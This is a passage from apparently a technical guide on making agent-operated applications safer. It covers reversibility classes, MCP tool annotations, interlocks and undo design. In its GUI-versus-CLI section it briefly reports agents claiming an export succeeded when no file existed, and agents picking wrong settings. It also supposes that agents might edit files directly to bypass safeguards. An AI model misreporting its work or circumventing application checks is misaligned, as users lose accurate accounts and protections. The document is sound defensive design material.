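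A condition for allowing an action is more reliable if the software can check it against the facts. Having to type "DELETE" may make a person stop and think, but a model can produce that word as easily as any other. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes checking that the agent's copy of a file is still current before the agent writes to it, which prevents the agent from overwriting someone else's simultaneous edits.

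*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes, but does not test, several interlocks for an office assistant. The environment would reject permanent deletions and any action on more than 100 items at once. This cap would mainly slow a runaway deletion rather than prevent it. Deleting 48,000 files, as in the unverified Claude Code case, would take 480 separate calls. At five seconds a call, the deletion would take 40 minutes instead of 103 seconds, giving a supervisor time to react. If a script can issue the calls, the delay disappears, so the cap should limit the number of items affected over a set period as well as in each call.

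A harness can go further and leave a dangerous tool out of the list it gives the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends this over checking permissions when the agent calls a tool, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, and there is no check for it to argue with or work around. This works only if no other tool does the same job. An agent without a "delete file" tool can still delete files if it can run shell commands.

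Separating dangerous controls from harmless ones helps prevent slips. On a screen, designers can place "Delete" far enough from "Rename" that a click meant for "Rename" can't land on it. In a command interface, they can make permanent deletion its own function instead of a setting on ordinary deletion, where one wrong word is enough to lose the data. Developers can then withhold that function from agents altogether.

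The table applies these ideas to the delete screen of a hypothetical notes application.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Icons for rename, archive and delete sit side by side, with names on hover | "Rename" and "Archive" have text labels, and "Move to Trash" is at the far end | Imprecise click, wrong button |
| Current folder | The name scrolls out of view | A fixed line reads "Fall 2026 syllabus: 3 of 41 notes selected" | Mode error |
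| Dialog | "Are you sure?", with "OK" as the default | The dialog lists the three titles and offers "Move 3 notes to Trash" or "Keep notes", which is the default | Wrong selection, accepting a default |
| Permanent deletion | A checkbox in the same dialog | Available only from the Trash screen, which the agent's account cannot open | Any error that would destroy data |
| Large selections | No limit | "Move to Trash" is inactive above 100 notes | Overly broad action |
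| Result | A message disappears after four seconds | "3 notes moved to Trash" stays until the next action, beside an undo button | Unnoticed error |

An agent that has wrongly decided to delete the syllabus can still do it on the new screen. The fixed line and the list of titles each make the conflict with its instructions easier to detect, but the agent may still miss it. If it does, the user can recover the notes from the Trash, which the agent can't empty.

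### A better screen or a command interface

A developer can let agents bypass the screen through commands or tool calls instead of redesigning it. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The first group could use only the graphical interface (GUI), through screenshots, clicks and typing. The second worked through a command-line interface (CLI) and could change things only with "skills", packaged commands for each application. Both groups had the same goals and starting states, and the same programs checked the results.

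The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2%, even though it used the newer GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% through commands. To find out why, the researchers examined 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind and assigned each failure one main cause:

- For the command agent, 93.8% of failures came from skills that lacked a necessary operation or didn't work as documented.
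- For the screen agent, 61.3% were failures to carry out the workflow, such as doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, the agent couldn't find or operate the right control. The researchers note that these two categories often overlap.

The commands were therefore the main problem. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers repaired them, the same command agent completed 69.3% of the tasks, more than any screen agent. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they used the checks to find out what was missing. But success in the word processor fell from 64.1% to 56.4% after the repairs.

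Screen agents were harder to help. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 exactly which menus and buttons to use for 176 tasks, it worked about 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. This seems to conflict with UI-Verse, where documented skills brought some of the largest gains. The smaller models in UI-Verse may have lacked knowledge that GPT-5.4 already had. UI-Verse also gave them operations they could run, while GPT-5.4 got only written directions.

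Like UI-Verse, this experiment didn't measure damage, but the individual failures suggest what to watch for. In one, a command couldn't read a file from FreeCAD, a design program, and the agent failed safely by reporting that the task was impossible. Another command agent had to change a preference in the audio editor Audacity, found no command for it, and settled on a plausible-looking but wrong setting. A screen agent went through Audacity's export dialog and declared the task finished, although no exported file existed. A user could easily mistake either of the last two failures for a success.

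The agents in the experiment were told not to edit an application's files directly. Outside the experiment, an agent that lacks a command it needs might well edit the files and bypass all of the application's safeguards. Developers who offer a command interface should therefore cover the common tasks fully, or have the commands return a clear refusal that directs the agent to the screen.

For actions that can destroy data, a narrow command is probably safer than a button. It names its target exactly, leaves a readable record and can leave out permanent deletion. A general-purpose shell has at best the first two advantages. The screen still has to be legible, both for tasks the commands don't cover and for the person supervising the agent. The application should enforce its limits in the code that carries out the deletion, so that they apply to both buttons and commands. If it enforces the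 100-note limit only by disabling a button, a tool call can still delete all 41 notes in the syllabus folder and every other folder too.

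## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

The redesigned notes application doesn't let agents delete anything permanently, because nobody could undo it. To make such decisions for a whole product, a developer has to know how reversible each agent-accessible function is. Agents increasingly use tools that make changes. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein in which tools that directly modify their environment grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

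The work starts with an inventory. For each action, the developer asks:

1. What exactly can the agent do? Buttons, commands and tool calls all count, and so do their options. "Delete" and "delete permanently" need separate entries.
2. What does the action change? This includes effects that don't appear on the screen, such as notices to other people, charges, and automations that start when a record changes.
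3. Who can reverse each effect with the access they already have: the agent, the user, an administrator or nobody?
4. What saved state does the reversal need? A log entry that a file changed at 14:02 doesn't contain the old text.
5. How long does the application keep that state?
6. Who may already have seen the result or acted on it?

A reversibility class condenses the answers into a label that a harness can check before it carries out a call.

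### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

- **R0, no effect.** The action changes nothing outside the agent. The agent may go ahead.
- **R1, restorable.** Someone can bring back the earlier state exactly. The agent may act, then notify the user.
- **R2, compensable.** A known further action leads to an equivalent state that the user accepts, at a limited cost known in advance. The agent asks first or stays within a pre-approved budget.
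- **R3, hard to recover.** Recovery takes a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here. The agent asks every time.
- **R4, irreversible.** The action discloses information, destroys data for good or has some other consequence that nobody can recall or compensate. The agent never does this on its own authority, though a person may explicitly approve it.

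R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. The party whose access the developer is assessing must already be able to write that state back without help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action's class depends on what the actor can access. Baude could restore the deleted lecture notes from Dropbox, so the deletion was R1 for Baude, assuming nobody else was using the folder. The same deletion would be R3 for an agent that could delete files but couldn't open Dropbox's version history, because a person would have to restore the notes.

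The condition about outsiders is the easiest to overlook. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did in response. The paper also describes one branch of a task reserving a room while another sends invitations that name it. If the first branch then releases the room, the guests have the wrong address, even though cancelling a reservation is normally harmless. An action's classification can therefore become wrong once something else depends on that action.

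Other researchers use simpler schemes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has three classes for actions on a screen: reversible, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form; compensatable, such as sending a notification that can be followed by a cancellation message; and irreversible, such as deleting an account's archives. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if it has an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is the same as doing nothing. This definition specifies the end state precisely, but it doesn't cover who can perform the inverse or who saw the result of the action before it was undone.

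### Eight actions in an office application

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to a hypothetical application for mail, calendars and files. The time limits and the fee are made up.

| Action | What changes | Who can reverse it, and how | For how long | Who may have seen it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Nothing | No need | No limit | Nobody | R0 |
| Edit a private draft | The text | The agent, from the saved earlier version | 30 days | Nobody | R1 |
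| Move a private file to the Trash | The file's location | The agent, from the Trash | 30 days | Nobody | R1 |
| Move a meeting and notify the guests | The user's calendar, the guests' calendars and inboxes | The agent restores the old time and sends a correction | Until guests rearrange their day | The guests | R2 |
| Pay for an order | The user's balance, the shop's stock | The agent cancels for a €5 fee | Until the shop dispatches it | The shop | R2 |
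| Change the account password | Sign-in on every device | The owner, through account recovery | While the recovery address works | Nobody | R3 |
| Send a message to a client | The client's inbox | Nobody | Never | The client | R4 |
| Empty the Trash | The files and their saved versions | Nobody | Never | Nobody | R4 |

Several of these labels hold only under the conditions in their row. Overwriting a paragraph is R4 if the application doesn't save the earlier version, no matter how private the draft is. Booking a non-refundable flight is also R4, although the agent pays for it in the same way as the order.

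The meeting is the most debatable entry. Under Waghmare and Sufi's current convention, a change that merely triggers a notification takes the class of the change itself, so the meeting would be R1. A stricter reader could choose R4, because the guests can't unread the notice. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. R2 seems the most sensible label where a second notice normally fixes the problem, but a team should write down its rule so that developers label similar functions the same way.

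The password change is in R3 partly because the scheme puts every change of credentials there, even though an agent that knew the old password might be able to restore it within seconds.

### Why the tool's name isn't enough

An action's class has to depend on the call's arguments, the values the agent fills in, as well as on the tool. For example, an "update event" calendar tool might have an option to notify guests. The call changes only a private entry when the option is off, but it also emails forty people when the option is on, which can't be undone.

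Waghmare and Sufi's classifier starts with the class that fits the tool's broadest effect. It then checks the call's arguments against an ordered list of rules, and the first match can lower the class. If an argument is missing or doesn't match any rule, the higher class stands. For example, a file tool with a preview option is R0 only when the call explicitly asks for a preview.

Each rule should describe a safe form of the call rather than list signs of danger. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data, so a rule shouldn't treat every such query as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi made a similar mistake when an AI assistant recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that names an output file.

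The rules gave the expected class in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the program follows the rules and don't test whether the rules are right.

Sometimes even a call's arguments aren't enough to tell whether it can be undone. An order that an agent could cancel at noon may have shipped by two. When an agent proposes a call, *POLAR* (2026) searches for steps that would reverse it from the current state and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. A true inverse gets its full weight *w*, a compensating action gets *w* × (1 − loss), and a reversal with a limit, such as a cancellation deadline, gets *w* if the limit still holds and 0 if it doesn't. External side effects always score 0. These scores are more up to date than a fixed label, but they still depend on someone having described the possible reversals correctly.

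The classifier treats any call it doesn't recognise as R4. This is a reasonable default because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds of someone's time, while wrongly assuming an action is reversible can destroy data. The default also gives developers a reason to label their tools.

The default is much less practical for agents that work through the screen, because a harness that sees only a click at certain coordinates would have to treat every click as irreversible. *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes training the agent to estimate reversibility itself. The agent would carry out actions it considers reversible and review the others more carefully first, and training would penalise irreversible errors more heavily. These estimates could help an agent decide where to slow down, but they are a poor basis for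 deciding which actions to allow, because an agent that has misread the screen will probably also misjudge whether its click can be undone.

### Reversibility and severity are different things

A reply of "Thanks, see you Thursday" to a client is R4 because nobody can recall it, but sending it by mistake does little harm. An order for €40,000 of equipment is R2 if the shop refunds cancelled orders in full within ten days. But if the agent pays for it from the account that has to cover tomorrow's salaries, the employees don't get paid on time.

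Some schemes combine reversibility and consequence in one scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action this way. Releasing a wire transfer is irreversible, filing a regulatory report is "irreversible, with legal effect", and creating further agents is "amplifying", which isn't a degree of reversibility. Blocking a payment card is graded as only partially reversible. A bank can lift the block quickly, but any harm the cardholder suffered in the meantime remains.

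A single scale hides why an action ranks where it does, though it is convenient for a bank that wants one list of permitted actions. A developer can make a deletion more reversible by keeping a copy, but needs a spending limit to protect the unpaid employees. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a taxonomy of the effects of actions in mobile apps, separates reversibility from effects on other people and from how long the effects last. Waghmare and Sufi also treat severity as a separate question. If they didn't, their rule for R4 would stop a mail agent from sending any routine reply that the user hadn't authorised.

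### The labels that MCP already offers

Tool annotations are the nearest thing to a common vocabulary for these properties. They joined the Model Context Protocol in March 2025 and let a server attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, defines them as follows:

- **Read-only:** the tool doesn't modify its environment. The default is false.
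- **Destructive:** the tool can make destructive changes. If the hint is false, the tool only adds things. The default is true.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is false.
- **Open-world:** the tool can interact with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does. The default is true.

A client should therefore treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and interact with external systems. This matches the R4 default for unknown calls.

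None of the four hints means "reversible". Deleting a file is idempotent, because deleting it again changes nothing, but the first deletion can still lose the file for good. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer could accurately mark it as non-destructive. The open-world hint is then the only warning, and it applies equally to a web search.

The hints may also be false. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a hint it can't trust. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), hints can inform confirmation prompts and policies, but guarantees have to come from firmer controls such as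 sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

Many servers leave the hints out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 locally installed servers from the official registry. Of these, 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Among 98,291 tools on remote servers surveyed by Trofimov and Novikov, only 26.0% had no annotations, but one publisher using a uniform template supplied 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, the figure rises to 47.2%.

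Most software that receives the destructive hint ignores it as well. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools. In 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the software either asked for approval regardless or didn't ask at all. If all of them followed the cautious defaults, far fewer destructive calls would run unapproved, but people would have to approve many more harmless ones.

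Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints leave out by comparing them with a registry they had compiled of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. From the hints, they classed read-only tools as R0 and all other open-world tools as R4. They classed the remaining tools as R1 if non-destructive and R3 if destructive. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118, about a quarter, got a different class from the one in the registry.

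The hints gave a higher class than the registry in 85 cases and a lower one in 33, so they were too cautious more often than too lax. For 20 tools, a harness relying on the hints would have skipped an approval required under the registry's label. Ten of these tools were irreversible according to the registry but read-only according to the hints. The hints misclassified all 13 R2 tools in the comparison because no combination of hints expresses compensation. Trofimov and Novikov reached the same conclusion from the specification, which gives servers no standard annotation to indicate that a refund exists.

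The annotation vocabulary may grow. An interest group of the Model Context Protocol project is considering annotations that change from call to call, and *SEP-1862* (2025) proposes a way to do this, with the fixed hints as a fallback. But Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in the July 2026 revision. For now, a developer can record a reversibility class in a tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries. Off-the-shelf clients won't read that class, so this works mainly where one organisation controls both the server and the harness.

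### How reliable the classes are

The 118 differences don't show that the hints were wrong, because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of these labels and rated 148 of the tools. His ratings matched the registry on only 75, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. His review also wasn't independent, because he is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches.

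Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable (R1) in the registry, he agreed on one and rated the other 30 higher. That is worrying because an agent can use R1 tools to make changes without asking first. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The pair's own recovery tests on files, Git, databases and browsers also showed that one R1 label holds only under certain conditions. Until independent reviewers have tested the scheme, a team would do well to verify every R1 label in its own product.

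The classes also did not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often different policies would have paused for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

The gate did better than the read/write rule on attacks. In 29 runs where the researchers could trace a successful attack to a particular action, the gate would have paused at that action every time, while the read/write rule would have done so 18 times. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as a way for data to leak out once the agent had read something. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared. The benefit therefore came from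 tracking where data could go, which a developer could also add to the read/write rule.

The gate had little room to make fewer requests, because it issues a request for everything rated R2 or higher, and only 31 of the 203 tools in the registry that have some effect are rated R1. The recordings were also an unfavourable test. About 96% of the gate's requests in the attack-free runs came from customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, where a saved copy of a file rarely helps. Simulating such copies removed only one of the 1,904 requests. An application in which agents mostly edit private documents might benefit more if its developer builds the version history that turns an edit from R4 into R1.

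## Building undo into an application

A version history helps only if the application saves the right information before each edit. Suppose an agent changes a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the application contains only the 60, and nobody can work out the old value from it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to reverse the changes agents make to their own software, uses this example and also covers the case where the setting didn't exist before the change. Undoing the change then means deleting the setting, so the application also has to record whether there was an old value.

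### Commands, inverses and saved states

A common way to build undo is to represent each change as a command object, a small record that holds the operation together with whatever is needed to reverse it. Myers and Kosbie (1996), in *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects*, describe one such design in Amulet, a toolkit for building interfaces. Each command stores the object it changed, the old value and the new value. Ordinary undo then works like this:

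1. The user turns a yellow circle blue. The application creates a command that lists the circle, the old value "yellow" and the new value "blue".
2. It carries out the command and adds it to the end of a history list.
3. When the user chooses "Undo", the application takes the last command in the history, sets the circle back to yellow and moves the command to a redo list.
4. "Redo" turns the circle blue again and moves the command back to the history.
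5. If the user makes a new change instead, the application empties the redo list.

Clearing the redo history after a new change can lose a lot of work. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes a Word 6 user who undoes up to 100 steps to find an earlier state, then accidentally touches the space bar while reaching for the redo button. The space counts as a new change, so the undone steps can no longer be restored. An agent can lose work the same way if it undoes several steps to inspect an earlier version and then makes an edit.

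A branching history avoids losing undone steps when someone makes a new edit. In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a media editor that people and agents share, an edit after an undo starts a new branch. The old branch keeps the undone steps, and the user can switch back to it.

Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. According to Dix and colleagues, early versions of Word treated every typed character as a separate step and could undo only the last one. Someone who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually typed several more characters before noticing, so undo could no longer restore the passage. Later versions group short runs of typing. Amulet groups commands in a hierarchy, so undoing a colour change resets both the object and the menu that shows its colour.

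An application can save whole states instead of using an inverse for every operation. Placemark's *How we implement undo/redo to make maps fearlessly* describes both approaches for a map editor. With saved states, undo replaces the current data with the previous version, and the versions can share their unchanged parts to save space. This works for any change, but restoring an old state also discards everything that happened since.

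Some systems combine an operation log with snapshots. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* logs every file it creates, modifies or deletes and keeps backup copies, and one command reverses the latest operation. It also saves snapshots in a separate "shadow" Git repository, from which it can restore the files as they were at each step.

Two recent experiments suggest that asking an agent to work out how to reverse its own change is an unreliable substitute for built-in undo. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), restoring a saved copy of an agent's earlier instructions brought back its original behaviour. When the researchers hid the old instructions and asked a model to write an undo, the behaviour didn't fully return. They tried only three such undos, all similar.

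In a larger experiment, Sah and colleagues had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, write changes to an agent's software along with a way to reverse each one. Of 478 changes that worked, 197 failed a recovery test that tried the reversal from many starting states. Repeated attempts at repair fixed none of them. One reason was that the available restore operations covered simple settings but not, for example, files or lists whose order matters. When the researchers added the missing operations, the model repaired 142 of the 143 changes that needed them. Current leading models are much stronger than gpt-oss-120b, but any model would struggle without the right operations, so the application should supply tested ones.

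### Undoing something other than the last step

Ordinary undo works backwards from the latest change. If a user discovers that the agent's first edit was wrong but the next twenty, including some of their own, were fine, they can't undo the first without undoing the rest.

In 1984 James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider treated editing as a script that the computer runs. *Reflections on Undo* explains that their model has three lists. The user history contains everything the user did, the active script contains the commands now in effect, and the pending script contains undone commands that the user can still redo. Under a script model, removing an earlier command should produce the document that would have existed without that command. Most later systems use an inverse model, which leaves the history unchanged and adds a reversing command at the end.

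Users don't consistently expect either the script model or the inverse model. Myers, Lai and colleagues, in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, asked nine Photoshop users about a picture in which an artist draws a star and then duplicates it. If the artist undid the creation of the original star, all nine expected the copies to stay, as in the inverse model. But if the artist had recoloured the star before copying it and then undid the recolouring, eight expected the copies to change colour too, as in the script model. The same question arises when an agent enters a wrong date in a template and makes ten letters from it. The user probably wants the date corrected in all ten, but wouldn't want deleting the template to delete the letters.

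Abowd and Dix (1992) concluded in *Giving undo attention* that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to support rather than a command to implement. The distinction matters most when several people edit the same document. In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix gives the example of Alison, who makes an edit just before Brian does. If Alison then presses "Undo", global undo removes Brian's edit because it came last, while local undo removes her own, as she would expect. A person working alongside an agent is in Alison's position, since the agent may have changed an off-screen paragraph a second before the person presses Ctrl+Z.

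Dix also shows that one action can be described as a click at certain coordinates, a click on "Delete", the deletion of the selected text, or the removal of characters 573 to 597. Each description can be wrong by the time someone wants to undo the action, because windows move, selections change and text shifts. A harness's log of clicks is therefore a poor basis for undo. The application has to record which object changed and how.

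In *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994), Berlage proposed letting users undo any command in the history by applying its reversal to the current state, if that still makes sense. The method ignores everything that happened after the command. Amulet works this way too. If a command turned an object from blue to yellow, undoing it makes the object blue again, whatever colour it is now. If the object no longer exists, the undo button is inactive.

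This is easy to understand, but it can overwrite later decisions. Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* illustrates a related problem with a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. If undoing the first operation means halving the radius, the result is 2, a size the circle never had. Restoring the stored value of 6, as Amulet would, discards the later choice of 4.

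Prakash and Knister's solution, also from 1994, checks the operations in between. The developer supplies three functions:

- **Conflict(A, B)** reports whether B depends on A, so that their order matters.
- **Transpose(A, B)** reorders two operations that don't conflict. It returns a pair (B′, A′) such that doing B′ and then A′ gives the same document as doing A and then B.
- **Inverse(A)** returns the operation that reverses A.

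To undo an old operation, the program swaps it with each later one in turn, adjusting it along the way, until it reaches the end of the history. The program then runs the inverse of the adjusted operation and adds that inverse to the history, so the user can also undo the undo. If the operation conflicts with a later one that is still in effect, the undo stops.

### An example with a conflict

A syllabus has three lines: "Week 1: Federalism", "Week 2: Commerce" and "Week 3: Speech". An agent and a user make three edits:

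- **A:** the agent inserts "Reading: pp. 40–52" as line 2.
- **B:** the agent changes that line to "Required reading: pp. 40–52".
- **C:** the user inserts "Office hours: Tuesday" as line 1.

The reading turns out to belong to another course, so A has to go, but the user wants to keep C. Ordinary undo would remove the office hours first. Running A's original inverse, "delete line 2", would be worse. C moved everything down by one, so line 2 is now "Week 1: Federalism". Selective undo proceeds as follows:

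1. The application compares A with B and finds a conflict, because B changed the line that A inserted. Both edits belong to the same agent task, so it undoes B first.
2. B changed line 2, but that line is now line 3 because of C. The application adjusts B accordingly and restores the earlier wording on line 3.
3. It returns to A. B no longer stands in the way, and C doesn't conflict with A. After the swap with C, A becomes an insertion at line 3.
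4. The application deletes line 3, which leaves the office hours and the three weeks.

Suppose that C had instead corrected the page numbers in the agent's line. C then conflicts with A, and no algorithm can remove the line and keep the correction. Prakash and Knister suggest showing the user all the conflicting operations and offering to undo them together. Their text-editing toolkit, DistEdit, reported the conflict and let the user go on to the next older operation. When an agent made the error, the application should show the line and ask whether to remove it, because a user who corrected the line may have meant to keep it.

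It is hard to define which edits conflict. DistEdit at first treated edits to neighbouring characters as conflicting, so if one user deleted a passage letter by letter and another typed something right after it, the first user couldn't get the passage back. Prakash and Knister relaxed the rule, but then undoing the deletions of "b" and "c" from "abcd" could produce "acbd". They fixed this by storing the exact point between characters where each edit took place. A developer today would probably do better to adopt a well-tested library for collaborative editing than to write these functions from scratch.

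### Adapting the history for agents

Myers and Kosbie suggested marking each command with a user ID, so an application can offer both "undo my last action" and "undo the last action". For agents, the mark should also identify the task and the request that started it. Users can't reliably remember which edits an agent made. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites research in which people misremembered whether text and ideas came from them or from AI, especially when they had combined their own work with the AI's. An agent that works under the user's account needs a separate identity in the history, or its edits will appear to be the user's.

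With these marks, one command can reverse a whole task. Prakash and Knister describe a similar use of tags, such as returning chapter 15 of a paper to its state at 5 pm last Tuesday. If some steps conflict with later edits, DistEdit undoes the rest. This partial undo is reasonable for text but risky when steps depend on each other. An application might restore a file's old name but leave links pointing to the new one. It is safer to show the user first which steps the application can reverse and which conflict.

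The history also has to cover every way an agent can make changes. Cassette-Editor sends manual edits and agent edits through the same code and records each accepted write as one step. If a tool call instead writes straight to the database, undo cannot reverse it. Cassette-Editor also rejects an agent's edit unless the agent has read the current version, and it blocks manual edits while the agent is working. This prevents many conflicts, but the user has to wait or pause the agent. The agent can undo steps regardless of who made them, which seems too broad a permission. A more cautious application would let an agent undo only its own steps unless the user asks for more.

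An agent shouldn't be able to erase the undo history. The shadow repository in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* is in the user's home directory, outside the project. It would survive an accident like the unverified deletion of 48,000 files, but not the deletion of the whole home directory. An application that runs on a server can keep its history under an account the agent can't use. On a personal computer, the operating system has to provide this protection, for example by taking snapshots of the whole disk.

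Finally, the agent has to be able to find the undo function. Apple's *Undo and redo*, a guide for app designers, recommends menu labels that name the action being undone, such as "Undo Typing", and scrolling to show the result. Both also help agents by putting the information in the accessibility tree or the next screenshot. Apple recommends dedicated undo buttons only when necessary, because people expect the standard menus, shortcuts and gestures. But agents can get stuck when the way back is a hidden shortcut, as Liu and colleagues described, so an application that supports agents has good reason to show a permanent undo button.

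App developers can't assume that the agent will have its own undo mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Keeping the work that came after the error

People often keep working after an agent makes an error, so a rollback can remove legitimate changes along with the error. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in November 2026 with four small text files. They applied an agent's edit to each file, in some cases followed it with someone else's edit, and then tried three ways of recovering.

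Restoring the whole file from a saved copy worked in all four cases where nobody had edited the file after the agent, but erased the later work in all eight cases where somebody had. A second method restored the file only if it hadn't changed since the agent's edit. This protected the later work every time but left the agent's error in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. When the agent's edit and the later edit were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four cases. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

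The tests on SQLite, a small database system, show why comparing the result with the original state isn't enough to tell whether a recovery succeeded. After an agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's original state exactly but destroyed the new row.

For changes to existing rows, Waghmare and Sufi used a safer command that restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. It preserved later edits to other rows and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row. Developers can use this pattern in many applications. The researchers made all their changes one after another, so they didn't test edits that happen during a recovery.

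Git's documented way to undo a commit, a "soft reset", moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files as they are. This worked for ordinary commits. But if the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files without the markers that record a merge in progress. And if a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

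A few checks can prevent these failures. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, the coding agent Aider refuses to undo a commit that it didn't make or that merges branches. It also refuses if the affected files contain newer uncommitted changes, or if someone has pushed the commit to a shared server.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens to a half-written draft when someone closes a browser tab:

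| How the page keeps the draft | Opening the address again | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the closed tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Lost | Restored | Lost |
| Session storage, meant to last as long as the tab | Lost | Restored | Lost |
| Local storage, updated at every change | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Local storage, first change only | First change only | Restored | First change only |
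| Rich-text editor, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The researchers operated the browsers in different ways, which may explain some of the differences in results. Developers can save every change in local storage, which worked in all three browsers. However, this failed in Chromium and Firefox when the browser restarted with a different user profile. A harness can't treat "close tab" as reversible without information about how the page stores its drafts.

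Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that the failures happen but not how often.

### Trash and retention periods

Many undo histories disappear when the user closes the document. In 2015, Myers and colleagues wrote that Photoshop's history panel also kept only 20 steps by default. One of their interviewees said, "If you rely on history, you're asking to get burned by it."

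An application should keep deleted items in a trash folder for a stated period. For each item, it should record the original location and sharing settings, who deleted it and for which task, and the date it will be permanently deleted. If a newer file has the same name, the application should restore the old one beside it under another name so that it doesn't overwrite the newer one.

Keeping undo history for a fixed period is safer than limiting it only by storage. Hex-Rays, the maker of the code-analysis program IDA, warns in its documentation that even the smallest action may become impossible to undo if later changes fill the undo buffer. Some very large actions generate so much undo data that IDA may not be able to reverse them. An agent that makes thousands of edits could similarly push a user's changes out of a limited history, so the application should give agent tasks a separate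 undo allowance.

The right retention period depends on when someone is likely to miss the item, so thirty days suits a shopping list better than lecture notes. Longer periods use more storage and keep data the user may want to destroy, so the user, but not the agent, should be able to delete it early. Earlier versions of files need the same retention as deleted files. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of damaged files, overwriting and other writes were slightly more common than deletions, and a trash folder doesn't protect against those.

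### Undo compared with warnings

A warning helps only if the person recognises the error before seeing its result. It also interrupts every correct action. If an agent makes 300 edits in a day and two are wrong, warning before each edit interrupts the person 300 times, while undo requires two corrections. Prakash and Knister add that undo encourages people to experiment, because they know they can go back. Undo is therefore usually the better choice for changes that stay inside the application.

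Undo can also create false confidence. In Word 5.1, undo worked almost all the time, but switching to or from the outline view disabled it. Dix and colleagues argue that people who are used to a reliable undo take more risks, and so make some irreversible errors they would otherwise have avoided. They support this with examples rather than measurements. The argument applies equally to someone who leaves an agent unsupervised because the application has an undo button. Developers can reduce the risk by labelling in advance the actions that undo doesn't cover.

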